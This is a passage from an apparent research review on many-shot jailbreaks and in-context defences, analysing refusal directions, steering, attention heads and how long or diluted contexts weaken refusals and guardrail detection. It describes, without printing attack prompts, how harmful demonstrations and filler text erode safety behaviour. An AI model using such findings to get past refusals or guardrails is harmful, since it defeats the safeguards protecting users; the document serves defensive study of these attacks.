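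The cosine similarity between the persona direction and the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B. It should be close to −1 if the persona direction worked by cancelling the refusal direction. The two directions are related, since these values are well beyond what randomly chosen directions gave. But squaring the values shows that only about 3% of the persona direction's squared length lies along the refusal direction in Llama, and about 8% in Qwen.

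These examples show that directions nearly at right angles can have opposite effects on refusal. Harmful demonstrations could plausibly move a model along the persona direction, because they show an assistant that always complies, while safe demonstrations could act on the refusal direction itself. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility. The persona direction came from written instructions, and models can process instructions and examples for the same task through different attention heads, so demonstrations may not move a model along that direction.

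Zhong and Li also extracted separate directions for opposite traits, such as hostile and patient, and found that adding them had roughly mirror-image effects on the replies. This is a reason to expect matching effects from some pairs of opposite behaviours, but the directions themselves may not be opposites, since the symmetry is in the replies.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

The axes in Chen and colleagues' plot are also ambiguous. Models usually refuse harmful requests presented alone and answer harmless ones, so the difference between the two groups reflects both how harmful the request is and whether the model is about to refuse. Movement towards the harmless side could mean that the model no longer represents the request as harmful, or that it still does but is about to answer anyway.

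Zhao and colleagues studied harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the instruction, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers after the user's message, they grouped by whether the model refused, so harmful requests that the model was about to answer lay among harmless requests. If Chen and colleagues recorded the drift at this second position, it could show only that the model was about to comply.

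Safe and harmful demonstrations could therefore both change whether the model refuses without changing how harmful it represents the request to be. If so, projections on the harmfulness axis at the end of the request would stay the same, while projections on the refusal axis at the end of the prompt would fall with harmful demonstrations and rise with safe ones.

If refusal has several directions, safe and harmful demonstrations could have opposite effects on the harmfulness axis but nearly unrelated effects on refusal. Harmful demonstrations might make the model represent the request as less harmful, which would weaken its usual safety refusal. Safe ones might make the model represent the request as more harmful, but lead it to copy the kind of refusal in the examples, which could lie along a different direction.

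Chen and colleagues place their safe demonstration after the request, so their defence can't work by reversing a change in the harmfulness reading at the end of the request. Safe demonstrations placed before the request could change that reading. The mechanism of a defence may therefore depend on where the developer puts the demonstrations.

Studies disagree on whether jailbreaks weaken only a model's refusal signal or also its internal judgement that a request is harmful, and little of the evidence concerns many-shot jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without reversing the harmfulness judgement, and that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on this judgement. If harmful demonstrations act like temporary fine-tuning, they should mostly lower refusal and leave the judgement intact. *HARC* (2026) also finds that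 the refusal and harmfulness directions are separable, but it finds that jailbreaks suppress both before the model starts its reply.

Multi-turn attacks offer a partial comparison because they also build up context before the final request. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) recorded activations during three kinds of these attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. As the conversations went on, activations at the user's messages separated harmful from harmless conversations more clearly. The directions that separated them were only weakly aligned with the direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones. So these attacks don't seem to work by hiding harm from the model, although the separation may grow partly because later messages state the harmful aim more openly.

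*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) seems to find the opposite: activations move towards the harmless region as turns accumulate. But it recorded activations at the tokens of the model's reply, whereas Husieva and Alvarez used the user's messages. Both results could hold if the model represents the request as harmful and its own answer as acceptable. A comparison of safe and harmful demonstrations would need to record activations at both positions in the same prompts.

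It would also need an axis that separates refusal from harmfulness. *ALTSTEER* (2026) builds one by taking the average activation for harmful prompts that the model refuses and subtracting the average for harmful prompts that it answers. Both groups are harmful, so the difference should mostly reflect refusal. For this question, the answered prompts should contain no harmful demonstrations. Otherwise, the axis would also include the demonstrations' other effects, and harmful demonstrations would move activations along it almost by definition.

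### Axes fitted on short prompts

Researchers usually fit these axes on single requests and then apply them to much longer prompts, where the same projection may no longer mean the same thing. For example, Lampinen and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer, and they added two examples of reversed answers. Its accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. Non-factual answers moved to the side of the axis where factual ones had been, and an axis fitted to ethical questions also reversed.

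One explanation is that the original axis marked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the axis to work under the opposite-day prompt too. Other conversations still reversed the refitted axis for questions on their own topic, but mostly not for general questions. A harmfulness axis could have the same weakness. After many harmful demonstrations, a low projection might mean that the request fits the pattern of the conversation, and the model might still be able to identify the request as harmful if asked.

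These shifts were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and slight in the 4-billion-parameter version. Mishra and colleagues used a model with only 1 billion parameters, and most recordings of refusal come from models with 7 or 8 billion. Demonstrations may therefore reorganise the activations of larger models more than these recordings show.

The amount of signal needed for refusal can also change. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary conversation with settings where the model could use software tools. With tools available, models still held substantial information about harmfulness, but the threshold at which it led to refusal was different. Much of the change appeared as soon as a tool was present, before anyone asked the model to use it. If demonstrations also change the threshold, two prompts with the same projection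 could lead to opposite replies, and a safe demonstration could restore refusal without moving the activation back.

Researchers could remove part of the problem by fitting the axis on prompts as long as the ones they are studying. As one control, Husieva and Alvarez put harmless exchanges before each harmful or harmless request and recomputed the harmfulness direction at that depth in the conversation. With the same control for many-shot prompts, researchers could tell whether an activation has moved along the axis or the axis itself has changed.

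## Interventions on activations and attention heads

Researchers alter a model's activations or switch off attention heads and check whether its replies change, which shows which of the recorded changes make it comply. The best evidence for a shared process is that the effect of steering adds to that of demonstrations in a simple, predictable way. The evidence on attention heads is weaker, because no published study appears to have disabled the heads behind one kind of demonstration and measured the effect on the other.

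### Steering and demonstrations in one formula

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, varied the number of demonstrations and the strength of a steering vector together. They used five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions, each asking whether a statement is something the model would say. Three sets, also used in earlier studies of many-shot jailbreaks, cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. The other two cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Every demonstration gave the answer that fitted the persona, and they measured the probability that the model would do the same on a new question. "Yes" was the fitting answer for only half the statements, so the model could not match the persona by always answering yes.

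Bigelow and colleagues made the steering vector by averaging the activations for fitting answers and subtracting the average for the opposite answers. They added this vector at one layer, scaled by a factor *m* that could be positive or negative. The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all released in 2024, with up to 128 demonstrations.

In their theory, demonstrations add evidence to the log-odds of the persona, as in the other Bayesian accounts, while steering changes the starting log-odds. If the model represents a persona by how far the activation lies along some direction, then a push along that direction should change the log-odds by the same amount in any prompt. The *N* demonstrations would supply *N* equal pieces of evidence, but learning slows down as examples accumulate, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply the total by *N*^(−*α*). The result is

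log-odds of the persona = *a·m* + *b* + *γ* · *N*^(1−*α*)

Here *b* is the starting log-odds, *a* is the effect of one unit of steering, and *γ* is the strength of the evidence. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover point:

*N** = [−(*a·m* + *b*)/*γ*]^(1/(1−*α*))

If *b* = −4, *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.5, the crossover point without steering is 4², or 16 demonstrations. Steering that lowers the log-odds by 1 moves it to 25, and lowering them by 2 moves it to 36. The first unit of steering delays the crossover by 9 demonstrations and the second by 11, because each further demonstration adds less evidence than the one before.

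Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants separately for each model and set of questions, then predicted behaviour at steering strengths that they had left out of the fit. The table shows how closely predictions and measurements correlated, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship:

| Model | Probability of fitting answer | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
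| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few demonstrations to adopt a persona, the correlation for behaviour was again 0.98.

These figures are impressive, but the fit already included every number of demonstrations at neighbouring strengths, so the test doesn't establish that the formula could forecast a 500-shot attack from shorter ones. Correlation also misses some kinds of error, since it would still be 1 if every predicted crossover point were double the measured one.

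### What the formula implies for safe demonstrations

Negative steering is the closest thing in these experiments to a safe demonstration. It delayed the rise of the persona, while positive steering brought it forward, so steering in either direction along one axis combined with the effect of demonstrations. We would expect this if safe and harmful demonstrations shared a learning process, but it is weak evidence that they share representations, because two influences can add in the log-odds without acting on the same activations.

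Bigelow and colleagues tested only prompts whose demonstrations all fitted the persona. Their derivation counts the answers that conflict with each alternative, though, so it extends directly to a prompt with *h* harmful and *s* safe demonstrations:

log-odds of compliance = *b* + *γ* · (*h* − *s*)/(*h* + *s*)^*α*

With the same constants, one safe demonstration moves the crossover point from 16 to about 19, and four move it to about 26. In a prompt with 105 harmful and 100 safe demonstrations, the evidence adds 0.35 to the log-odds, less than a single harmful demonstration adds alone. In the two-source theory of Wei and colleagues, the same prompt is as dangerous as one with five harmful demonstrations.

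In this formula, the number of harmful demonstrations that two safe ones cancel depends on how many harmful ones there are. They cancel 3.7 of five and 4.7 of ten. On Vicuna, two safe demonstrations cancelled about one of five and almost four of ten, so the formula doesn't reproduce those results with these constants. But it shows that this kind of variation is compatible with a single learning process, which makes the Vicuna results weaker evidence against a single process.

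In this version of the theory, steering and safe demonstrations also differ in how their effects depend on the length of the attack. A steering vector lowers the log-odds by the same amount however long the attack is, but one safe demonstration lowers them by 0.36 when there are 16 harmful demonstrations and by only 0.09 when there are 256. If that is right, experiments with steering overestimate how well a fixed number of refusals would protect against a long attack.

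### Where steering and demonstrations differ

A yes/no question about a persona is a much simpler test than a harmful request, because the model has to choose one word and neither answer is a refusal. Bigelow and colleagues also got good predictions (a correlation of 0.96) on a task with three possible answers, in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for the sentiment of financial news. They didn't test any task in which the model could decline to answer.

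Refusal also differs from these personas because a safety-trained model already favours it. The closest comparison is a further test on traits that models readily claim, such as an interest in science, where the correlation was 0.87. The formula may describe behaviour that a model already favours less accurately, or the correlation may be lower because the probabilities started high and had less room to vary.

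Steering worked only within limits. On Llama-3.1-8B, the formula held for strengths between −3 and 3 on the psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism questions, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two question sets. Beyond some strength, the answers drifted towards chance, even after many demonstrations. In each of the three main models, steering was most effective at one particular layer. It had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini.

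*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compared a model's activations on the same reply with and without a prompt that encouraged a trait such as sycophancy. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, while the usual steering method adds the same vector at every token. Safe demonstrations may therefore act at a few decisive tokens, and a constant vector could match their average effect on refusal without producing it in the same way.

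### Averaging over demonstrations

Steering experiments alter activations directly, so they can't show how demonstrations change them. That change must happen through attention heads, and the best-known candidates are induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. Induction heads rely on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each token, which token came before it. This lets them find what followed the current token earlier in the text.

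Anil and colleagues used a generalised version of this process to explain why many-shot jailbreaks follow a power law. In their toy model, early layers gather the information in each demonstration at its last token. One attention head then attends equally to all these tokens and averages what it finds:

output = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ)/*n*

Each *v* is what the head would pass on if it attended to that demonstration alone. Later layers have no other access to the demonstrations. As *n* grows, the average settles down, and its squared distance from the long-run value shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. The expected success of the attack then approaches its limit in the same way:

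expected success = limit + *c*/*n*

This is a power law with an exponent of 1. The toy model doesn't explain why larger Claude models had steeper slopes, since its exponent is the same for every model. In the toy model, more demonstrations help the attacker only if *c* is negative, and the sign of *c* depends on how the later layers respond to variation in the average.

Anil and colleagues suggest that the 1/*n* term may also arise because attention shifts from the first token of the prompt to the demonstrations as they accumulate.

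Safe demonstrations fit naturally into the toy model. If a refusal contributes *v*(safe) and a compliant answer contributes *v*(harmful), the head passes on

(*h* · *v*(harmful) + *s* · *v*(safe))/(*h* + *s*)

The same head would then produce both effects, and the proportion of refusals would matter more than their number. Twenty refusals added to 205 harmful demonstrations make up 9% of the total, so they should have little effect, as Anil and colleagues found. Added to eight harmful demonstrations, they make up 71% and should have a large effect. This second prediction is hard to test on Claude 2.0, because eight harmful demonstrations succeeded on at most about 1% of requests even without a defence.

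Anil and colleagues left tests of the toy model for later work, and nobody appears to have published one for many-shot jailbreaks.

### Which heads carry in-context learning

Later research suggests that induction heads may not be the most important attention heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt compared them with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that the examples show. To find these heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples, then inserted it into prompts with shuffled example answers. They identified function-vector heads as those whose output did most to restore the right answer.

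Yin and Steinhardt disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads in 12 models released between 2019 and 2023, with ten examples per prompt. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy most. Disabling induction heads reduced it too, but mainly because some of them also acted as function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while leaving the top function-vector heads intact reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. During training, many function-vector heads started out as induction heads.

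The result depends on the measure. Induction heads mattered more when Yin and Steinhardt measured how much better a model predicts ordinary text late in a passage than early in it. Studies of many-shot jailbreaks also use two measures, the loss on a harmful reply and the attack success rate. Induction heads might lower the loss by making the wording of a reply easier to predict, while function-vector heads might determine whether the model complies. This is speculative, since Yin and Steinhardt didn't study refusal.

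*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives induction heads a larger role. It distinguishes heads that recognise what kind of answer the examples call for from heads that work out the answer to the current question. The recognition heads attend more to the example answers, and some of the top induction heads rank high among them. Safe and harmful demonstrations mostly show what kind of reply to give, so recognition heads could plausibly mediate both effects.

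### A circuit with competing examples

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how models with 3 to 4 billion parameters handle examples with two competing answers. The examples pair sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence to the position of its label. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in later layers attend to labels whose sentences belong to the same class as the new one, and copy those labels. These counts are for Qwen3-4B, but Gao and Gao found the same general process in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

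In this example, opposite demonstrations act through the same mechanism. The heads that copy the class write both labels along a single axis, with one class at each end. Disabling twenty of the later heads in Qwen lowered the log-odds of the correct label by 0.74, while disabling twenty random heads barely changed them.

The circuit can't apply unchanged to safe and harmful demonstrations. In the labelling task, the new sentence matches only one class of examples, so the model can copy that class's label. When every demonstration contains a harmful request, but some replies refuse and others comply, all the demonstrations match the new request. The later heads would then copy a mixture of refusal and compliance, much like the averaging head in the toy model. The circuit does suggest that benign demonstrations had so little effect on compliance in Dai and Patel's mixed prompts because harmless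 requests are a poor match for a harmful one.

Gao and Gao also found that extra matching examples share a fixed amount of attention. One head gave 18% of its attention to the matching labels when there were six and 19% when there were nine. The strongest of the later heads also kept a nearly constant share on the first token of the prompt. This counts against the idea that demonstrations gain influence by drawing attention away from that token. However, Gao and Gao mostly used up to 12 examples and never more than 18, far fewer than in a many-shot jailbreak.

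When the labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", about half of the model's preference followed the examples and half followed the words' ordinary meanings. The half based on meaning lay mostly outside the circuit. Refusal could have a similar structure, with the default from safety training located in a different part of the model from the influence of demonstrations. This would help explain how safety training can change the starting point of a many-shot curve without changing its slope.

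Another group of 24 heads makes the model less likely to output whichever label came last. Disabling them raised the log-odds of the right label by 1.39, but left the model biased towards the most recent label. If heads like these acted on whole replies, they would weaken the effect of a refusal at the end of a prompt. But Chen and colleagues found a refusal most effective there, so either such heads don't act on refusals or another effect outweighs theirs.

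### Heads for refusing and heads for continuing

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that directly affect refusal under a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue text. They switched off influential heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B and measured how often the models then complied. They called a head a safety head if compliance rose without it, and a continuation head if compliance fell. Amplifying safety heads reduced compliance and amplifying continuation heads increased it, so refusal in these models depends on competition between the two groups.

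Continuation heads could carry the effects of both safe and harmful demonstrations, because the natural continuation of a series of answers is another answer of the same kind, whether compliant or refusing. Alternatively, safe demonstrations could work through safety heads and harmful ones through continuation heads. Deng and colleagues found the continuation heads with an attack that contains no demonstrations, so their results don't favour either possibility.

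There is some evidence that continuing a harmful pattern affects a model differently from reading harmful text. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) presents the same harmful answers either as behaviour for the model to continue or as evidence about a third party, and concludes that this framing affects whether the misconduct spreads to unrelated questions. However, the study is about broad misconduct and doesn't look at individual attention heads.

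Yin and colleagues found that attacks suppressed some attention heads and left others active. They traced the suppression to the text the attack added, since the request itself affected both groups of heads in much the same way. In a many-shot jailbreak, the added text is the harmful demonstrations, so these might suppress refusal-related heads as well as encourage the model to continue the pattern. Replacing them with safe demonstrations would show whether the same heads become more active than they are for the request alone, which would mean that one group of heads responds in opposite directions to the two kinds of demonstrations.

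To test whether safe and harmful demonstrations act through shared components, the obvious choice is to disable the continuation heads, first in prompts with only safe demonstrations and then in prompts with only harmful ones. Disabling safety heads is less informative because it would make refusal less likely regardless of how the demonstrations affected the model.

The test should switch heads off completely. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), removing selected heads reduced harmful compliance and mostly spared benign behaviour, but turning the same heads partly up or down had weak and inconsistent effects. Complete removal can still mislead because, according to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, the effects of removing several heads don't simply add up, and a later layer may compensate for the loss of one head by relying on another. A head could therefore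 contribute to the effects of both safe demonstrations and many-shot jailbreaks, yet seem unnecessary for either.

### The missing test

The most direct test of a shared axis would extract a vector from safe demonstrations, reverse it, and see whether it has the same effect as harmful ones. No published study appears to have done this. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Put the same requests after safe demonstrations and after harmless exchanges of similar length, and record the activations at the end of each prompt.
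2. Subtract the average for the harmless exchanges from the average for the safe demonstrations. Call the difference *d*.
3. Add *d* to the activations in prompts without safe demonstrations, then subtract it instead, and measure the crossover point each time.
4. Repeat this with a vector from harmful demonstrations and with random vectors of the same length.

Suppose adding *d* raises the crossover point from 16, as in the earlier example, to 25. If both kinds of demonstration act along one axis, the crossover formula predicts that subtracting *d* should lower it to 9. Subtracting *d* should also make the activations in later layers resemble those that harmful demonstrations produce. If adding *d* strengthened refusal but subtracting it did little, safe demonstrations would probably be acting through a mechanism that harmful ones don't simply reverse.

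Success in step 3 wouldn't be enough, because many vectors can weaken refusal. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites a finding that the more closely a steering vector aligns with the refusal direction, the more it damages safety. A vector from safe demonstrations will very likely overlap with that direction, so subtracting the vector could make a model comply for the same reason that subtracting the refusal direction does. Researchers would need to remove the overlap, check whether the rest of *d* still had an effect, and compare that remainder with the vector from harmful demonstrations.

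The size of the steering vector also matters, because a vector that works only when it is much larger than the change demonstrations make to the model's activations is poor evidence of what demonstrations do. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) controls for this on ordinary tasks. It compares steering with the change that correct examples make to the activations, and tests the steering vector at the size of that change.

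The closest existing experiment is a side test by Bigelow and colleagues. Using the psychopathy questions and Llama-3.1-8B, they built steering vectors with up to 128 demonstrations before the question. Surprisingly, when all the vectors were scaled to the same length, those built with demonstrations had a weaker effect than the original vector, built from the question alone. Adding just one demonstration also sharply reduced the vector's similarity to the original.

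The scaling may explain part of this. The vectors became much longer after the first demonstration, perhaps because they picked up differences unrelated to the persona. Suppose the original vector has length 5, all of it along the persona axis, and the new one has length 10 but still has 5 along that axis. Scaling the new vector down to length 5 leaves 2.5 along the axis, so its effect is weaker even though the demonstrations did not weaken the persona signal. A test with safe demonstrations should therefore use both unscaled and scaled vectors.

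*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the right design. For 36 behaviours, it builds some of its steering vectors from prompts with five examples that encourage the behaviour and prompts with five that discourage it. But this method subtracts one set of activations from the other, so it produces a single axis even if the two sets of examples act along different ones. To find out whether the axes differ, researchers would have to compare each set with neutral examples and keep the two vectors separate.

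## Rival explanations: length, attention and format

A demonstration shows the model a request and a reply, but it also makes the prompt longer, adds a finished exchange and competes with the rest of the text for attention. Theories that treat safe and harmful demonstrations as one process are about what the demonstrations show. Most experiments measure everything at once. If the effects simply add up, we can write

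change in log-odds of compliance = *P* + *C*

where *P* is the effect of having any examples of that length and format in the prompt, and *C* is the effect of their content. A shared learning process requires *C* to be positive for harmful demonstrations and negative for safe ones, but puts no condition on *P*. Suppose *P* is +0.5, and *C* is +0.4 for harmful demonstrations and −0.4 for refusals. The harmful demonstrations then raise the log-odds of compliance by 0.9, and the refusals raise them by 0.1. One process with exactly opposite effects would look like an attack that works and a defence that slightly backfires.

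### Long prompts without harmful examples

Kim and colleagues argue that many-shot jailbreaks work mainly through length, which belongs to *P*. They tested models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families, all released in 2024, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. They filled the context with harmful demonstrations, ordinary questions and answers, an equal mixture of the two, continuous prose or meaningless text. They kept the full-length versions within 2% of each other in length. For the tests, they used 50 harmful requests that models had refused without any examples, and ran each test five times, shuffling the examples each time.

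Long contexts of harmless or meaningless text also weakened refusal. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers weakened it more than harmful demonstrations did. When 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful demonstrations filled the context, the attack success rate mostly followed the context's length rather than the number of demonstrations. This is a problem for any theory in which each demonstration is a separate piece of evidence, although a long demonstration might be stronger evidence than a short one.

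However, each prompt in the main tests opened with an instruction telling the model to drop its safeguards. With a neutral opening, the models mostly kept refusing until the context approached its maximum length. So the main results show that a long context helps a hostile instruction succeed, not that length alone overturns refusal. Even near the maximum, part of the weakening of refusal could be the general decline that Arora and colleagues avoided when they fitted their curves.

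The Llama results also show that content mattered, because harmful and harmless contexts of the same length had different success rates. Surprisingly, the harmful ones succeeded less often. Fine-tuning may have reversed the expected effect. Meta reported that it had fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to better resist many-shot jailbreaks, and when Kim and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B before instruction tuning, harmful examples increased vulnerability while harmless ones did not.

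The same experiments cast some doubt on the loss curves behind the power law. As harmful demonstrations accumulated, Llama-3.1-8B's loss on harmful replies fell steadily, but its attack success rate stayed near zero over most of the range. Loss may be the more sensitive measure, as Anil and colleagues intended. But loss also tends to fall as the preceding context grows, so part of the drop may come from *P*. Measuring the same loss after harmless examples of equal length would show how much of the drop does.

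None of these contexts contained refusals, so the study can't tell us whether the in-context defence also depends on length.

### Length has no fixed direction

Later work on models from 2025 makes it seem unlikely that longer prompts affect refusals the same way in every model. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested language models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to most of the prompts. With random tokens after the task description, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, to about 10% according to the paper's abstract but by half according to its results section. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks, and padding didn't reduce its refusal rate.

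Counting only refusals in a study of many-shot jailbreaks could make a confused model look jailbroken, because a model can refuse less often without complying more often. By 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks had dropped to zero, so it had largely stopped being able to do anything. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of its extra refusals had nothing to do with safety training.

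### Changing the content at a fixed number of examples

The clearest evidence for *C* comes from much shorter prompts. Zhang and colleagues kept the total at eight examples and varied how many were harmful. They also tested four harmful examples with nothing added. As before, they had altered the target requests to make them harder to refuse. These are the success rates for text attacks:

| Model | 2 harmful, 6 benign | 4 harmful, 4 benign | 8 harmful | 4 harmful only |
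|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 28.6% | 35.7% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.8% | 38.5% | 53.1% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16.5% | 30.1% | 40.1% | 37.6% |

Replacing benign examples with the same number of harmful ones raised the attack's success rate. Adding four benign examples to four harmful ones made the prompt longer but lowered the success rate in all 21 comparisons, which covered seven models and attacks through text, images or both. If the presence of examples were the main cause of the attack's success, adding more should have raised the rate.

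This doesn't contradict the results on very long contexts, because *P* could be negligible with eight examples and large at 100,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues treat the benign examples as evidence for safe behaviour, so these examples may not be neutral filler.

They also tested format by spreading the same harmful examples over several turns of conversation. On Qwen3-VL-8B, eight text examples succeeded 47.1% of the time this way and 53.1% in a single turn. The success rate still rose with the number of examples, so format seems to change the size of the effect but not cause it. Ackerman and Panickssery also conclude that many-shot jailbreaks don't depend on one prompt format, because they work on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta. Their evidence is weaker, since all those prompts still consisted of questions followed by answers.

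### The attention-dilution argument

Attention offers one way for length to weaken refusal, because new text takes some of the fixed total from old text. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this to explain why examples might undermine a written safety instruction. If the instruction has length *L*₀ and the examples have total length *L*, they argue that the expected share of attention on the instruction shrinks in proportion to

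*L*₀/(*L*₀ + *L*)

If every word drew equal attention, adding 75 words of examples to a 26-word instruction would reduce the instruction's share of attention to 26% of what it was, ignoring the user's request. If the request and its disguise take up another 200 words, the share falls only from 11.5% to 8.6%. Dilution seems too small to matter much with three examples, though it could matter with hundreds.

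In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested dilution directly in guardrails, models that classify text as safe or unsafe. They hid harmful passages in neutral text and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 guardrails, the share of harmful passages detected fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. When they filled the same length by repeating the harmful passage, detection fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Most of the loss therefore came from the shrinking proportion of harmful text, and a smaller part from length itself.

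In the six guardrails whose attention was measured, neutral filler made the text 128 times as long but cut attention to the harmful passage only by a factor of three to five. Attention therefore doesn't spread evenly over words, contrary to the simple formula. Increasing attention to the passage eightfold in heads that normally focus on it raised detection by 6.4 points, while doing the same in randomly chosen heads didn't help. Removing the filler raised detection by about 22 points, so the attention of these heads accounts for only part of the detection lost to filler.

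If chat models recognise harmful requests in a similar way, harmless filler should hide a request better than harmful demonstrations do, because a many-shot jailbreak consists largely of harmful text. That fits what Kim and colleagues found on Llama, but not the results from the eight-example prompts, where success rose with the proportion of harmful examples. Dilution is plausibly part of *P*, but it can't replace *C*.

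Chen and colleagues reject attention distraction as a full explanation because they recorded the activation drifting steadily. But harmless exchanges of the same length might move the activation along the same path, in which case the drift would belong to *P*.

### Three refusals or three harmless exchanges

Wang and colleagues compared two instructions placed at the start of the prompt. One, the role prompt, tells the model that it is a safe and harmless assistant. The other, the task prompt, tells it that its task is to give safe answers. Both also tell it to refuse harmful requests. After each instruction they added three harmless exchanges, three refusals of harmful requests, or nothing. They applied six attacks, none of them a many-shot jailbreak, to each of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set.

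They measured the safe rate, the share of replies that a judge model classified as safe. With the role prompt, adding examples changed it by between +4.5 and −13.2 percentage points. With the task prompt, the changes ranged from +4.7 to −21.2. Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts, but their averages don't all cover the same models. The role-prompt gains leave out Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, while the task-prompt losses include it. The table recalculates the AdvBench averages from the results for each model and adds the paper's averages across four datasets, with their standard deviations:

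| Prompt and examples | Stated average | All five models | Without the reasoning model | Four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role, harmless | +2.0 | +0.1 | +1.4 | −0.6 ± 3.1 |
| Role, refusals | +2.2 | −0.9 | +2.2 | −0.9 ± 5.4 |
| Task, harmless | −6.6 | −6.6 | −7.0 | −3.0 ± 7.6 |
| Task, refusals | −8.7 | −8.7 | −6.9 | −4.0 ± 5.4 |

When all five models are included, the role prompt no longer benefits. The stated gain of +2.0 from harmless examples matches neither the figures that include the reasoning model nor those that exclude it. Every average across the four datasets is negative, and each is smaller in magnitude than its spread.

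Percentages understate gains near 100%, though. Pangu-Embedded-7B's rise from 94.9% to 99.2% with the role prompt and harmless examples is +1.9 in the log-odds of a safe reply, almost as large as the −2.2 for the 21.2-point loss. On this scale, the average change across all five models with the role prompt is +0.6 for harmless examples and +0.4 for refusals, compared with −0.5 and −0.8 with the task prompt. The contrast between the prompts still holds on AdvBench, but it depends heavily on a few replies, since a safe rate of 99.8% means about six unsafe replies out of 3,120.

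Attention dilution doesn't explain the contrast either way. The two instructions are 22 and 26 words long, and both come before the examples, so both should lose about the same share of attention. Wang and colleagues attribute the role prompt's resilience to its position at the start, but the task prompt is also at the start. They also say that refusals damaged the task prompt more than harmless exchanges did because the refusals were longer. They don't report the lengths, and the refusal is slightly shorter in the one sample of each that they print. Without the reasoning model, the two kinds of example did equal damage. Wang and colleagues didn't measure attention, and they describe their explanations as hypotheses.

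### When harmless examples help and refusals hurt

In the two-source theory, an exchange about the capital of France should barely affect refusal, because the harmful source and the safe source would both produce the answer Paris. A refusal should always make compliance less likely. If harmless exchanges help as much as refusals do, the benefit probably comes from *P*, and it isn't evidence that the model learned to refuse from the examples.

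Harmless exchanges sometimes help as much as refusal-style examples. Zhang and colleagues cut the success rate of text attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B from 53.1% to 41.0% with refusal-style examples, and to 36.5% with benign replies. The benign replies did better in all nine comparisons across three test sets, although the two kinds of example also came with different images. A harmless question had a similar effect in Jordan's experiments.

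A drop in safety after refusals is harder to interpret. On Qwen-7B-Chat, adding refusals to the task prompt lowered the safe rate from 96.5% to 82.9%, but adding harmless exchanges instead lowered it further, to 75.3%. If the harmless exchanges are used to measure *P*, the content of the refusals raised the log-odds of a safe reply by about 0.5. This result is compatible with a shared learning process, even though the refusals seemed to make the model less safe.

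Qwen3-8B gave the opposite result. Harmless exchanges raised its safe rate with the task prompt from 93.1% to 97.8%, while refusals lowered it to 82.4%. The content of the refusals seems to have lowered the log-odds of a safe response by about 2.3 compared with harmless exchanges. A process that simply counts refusals as evidence for refusing can't produce this drop.

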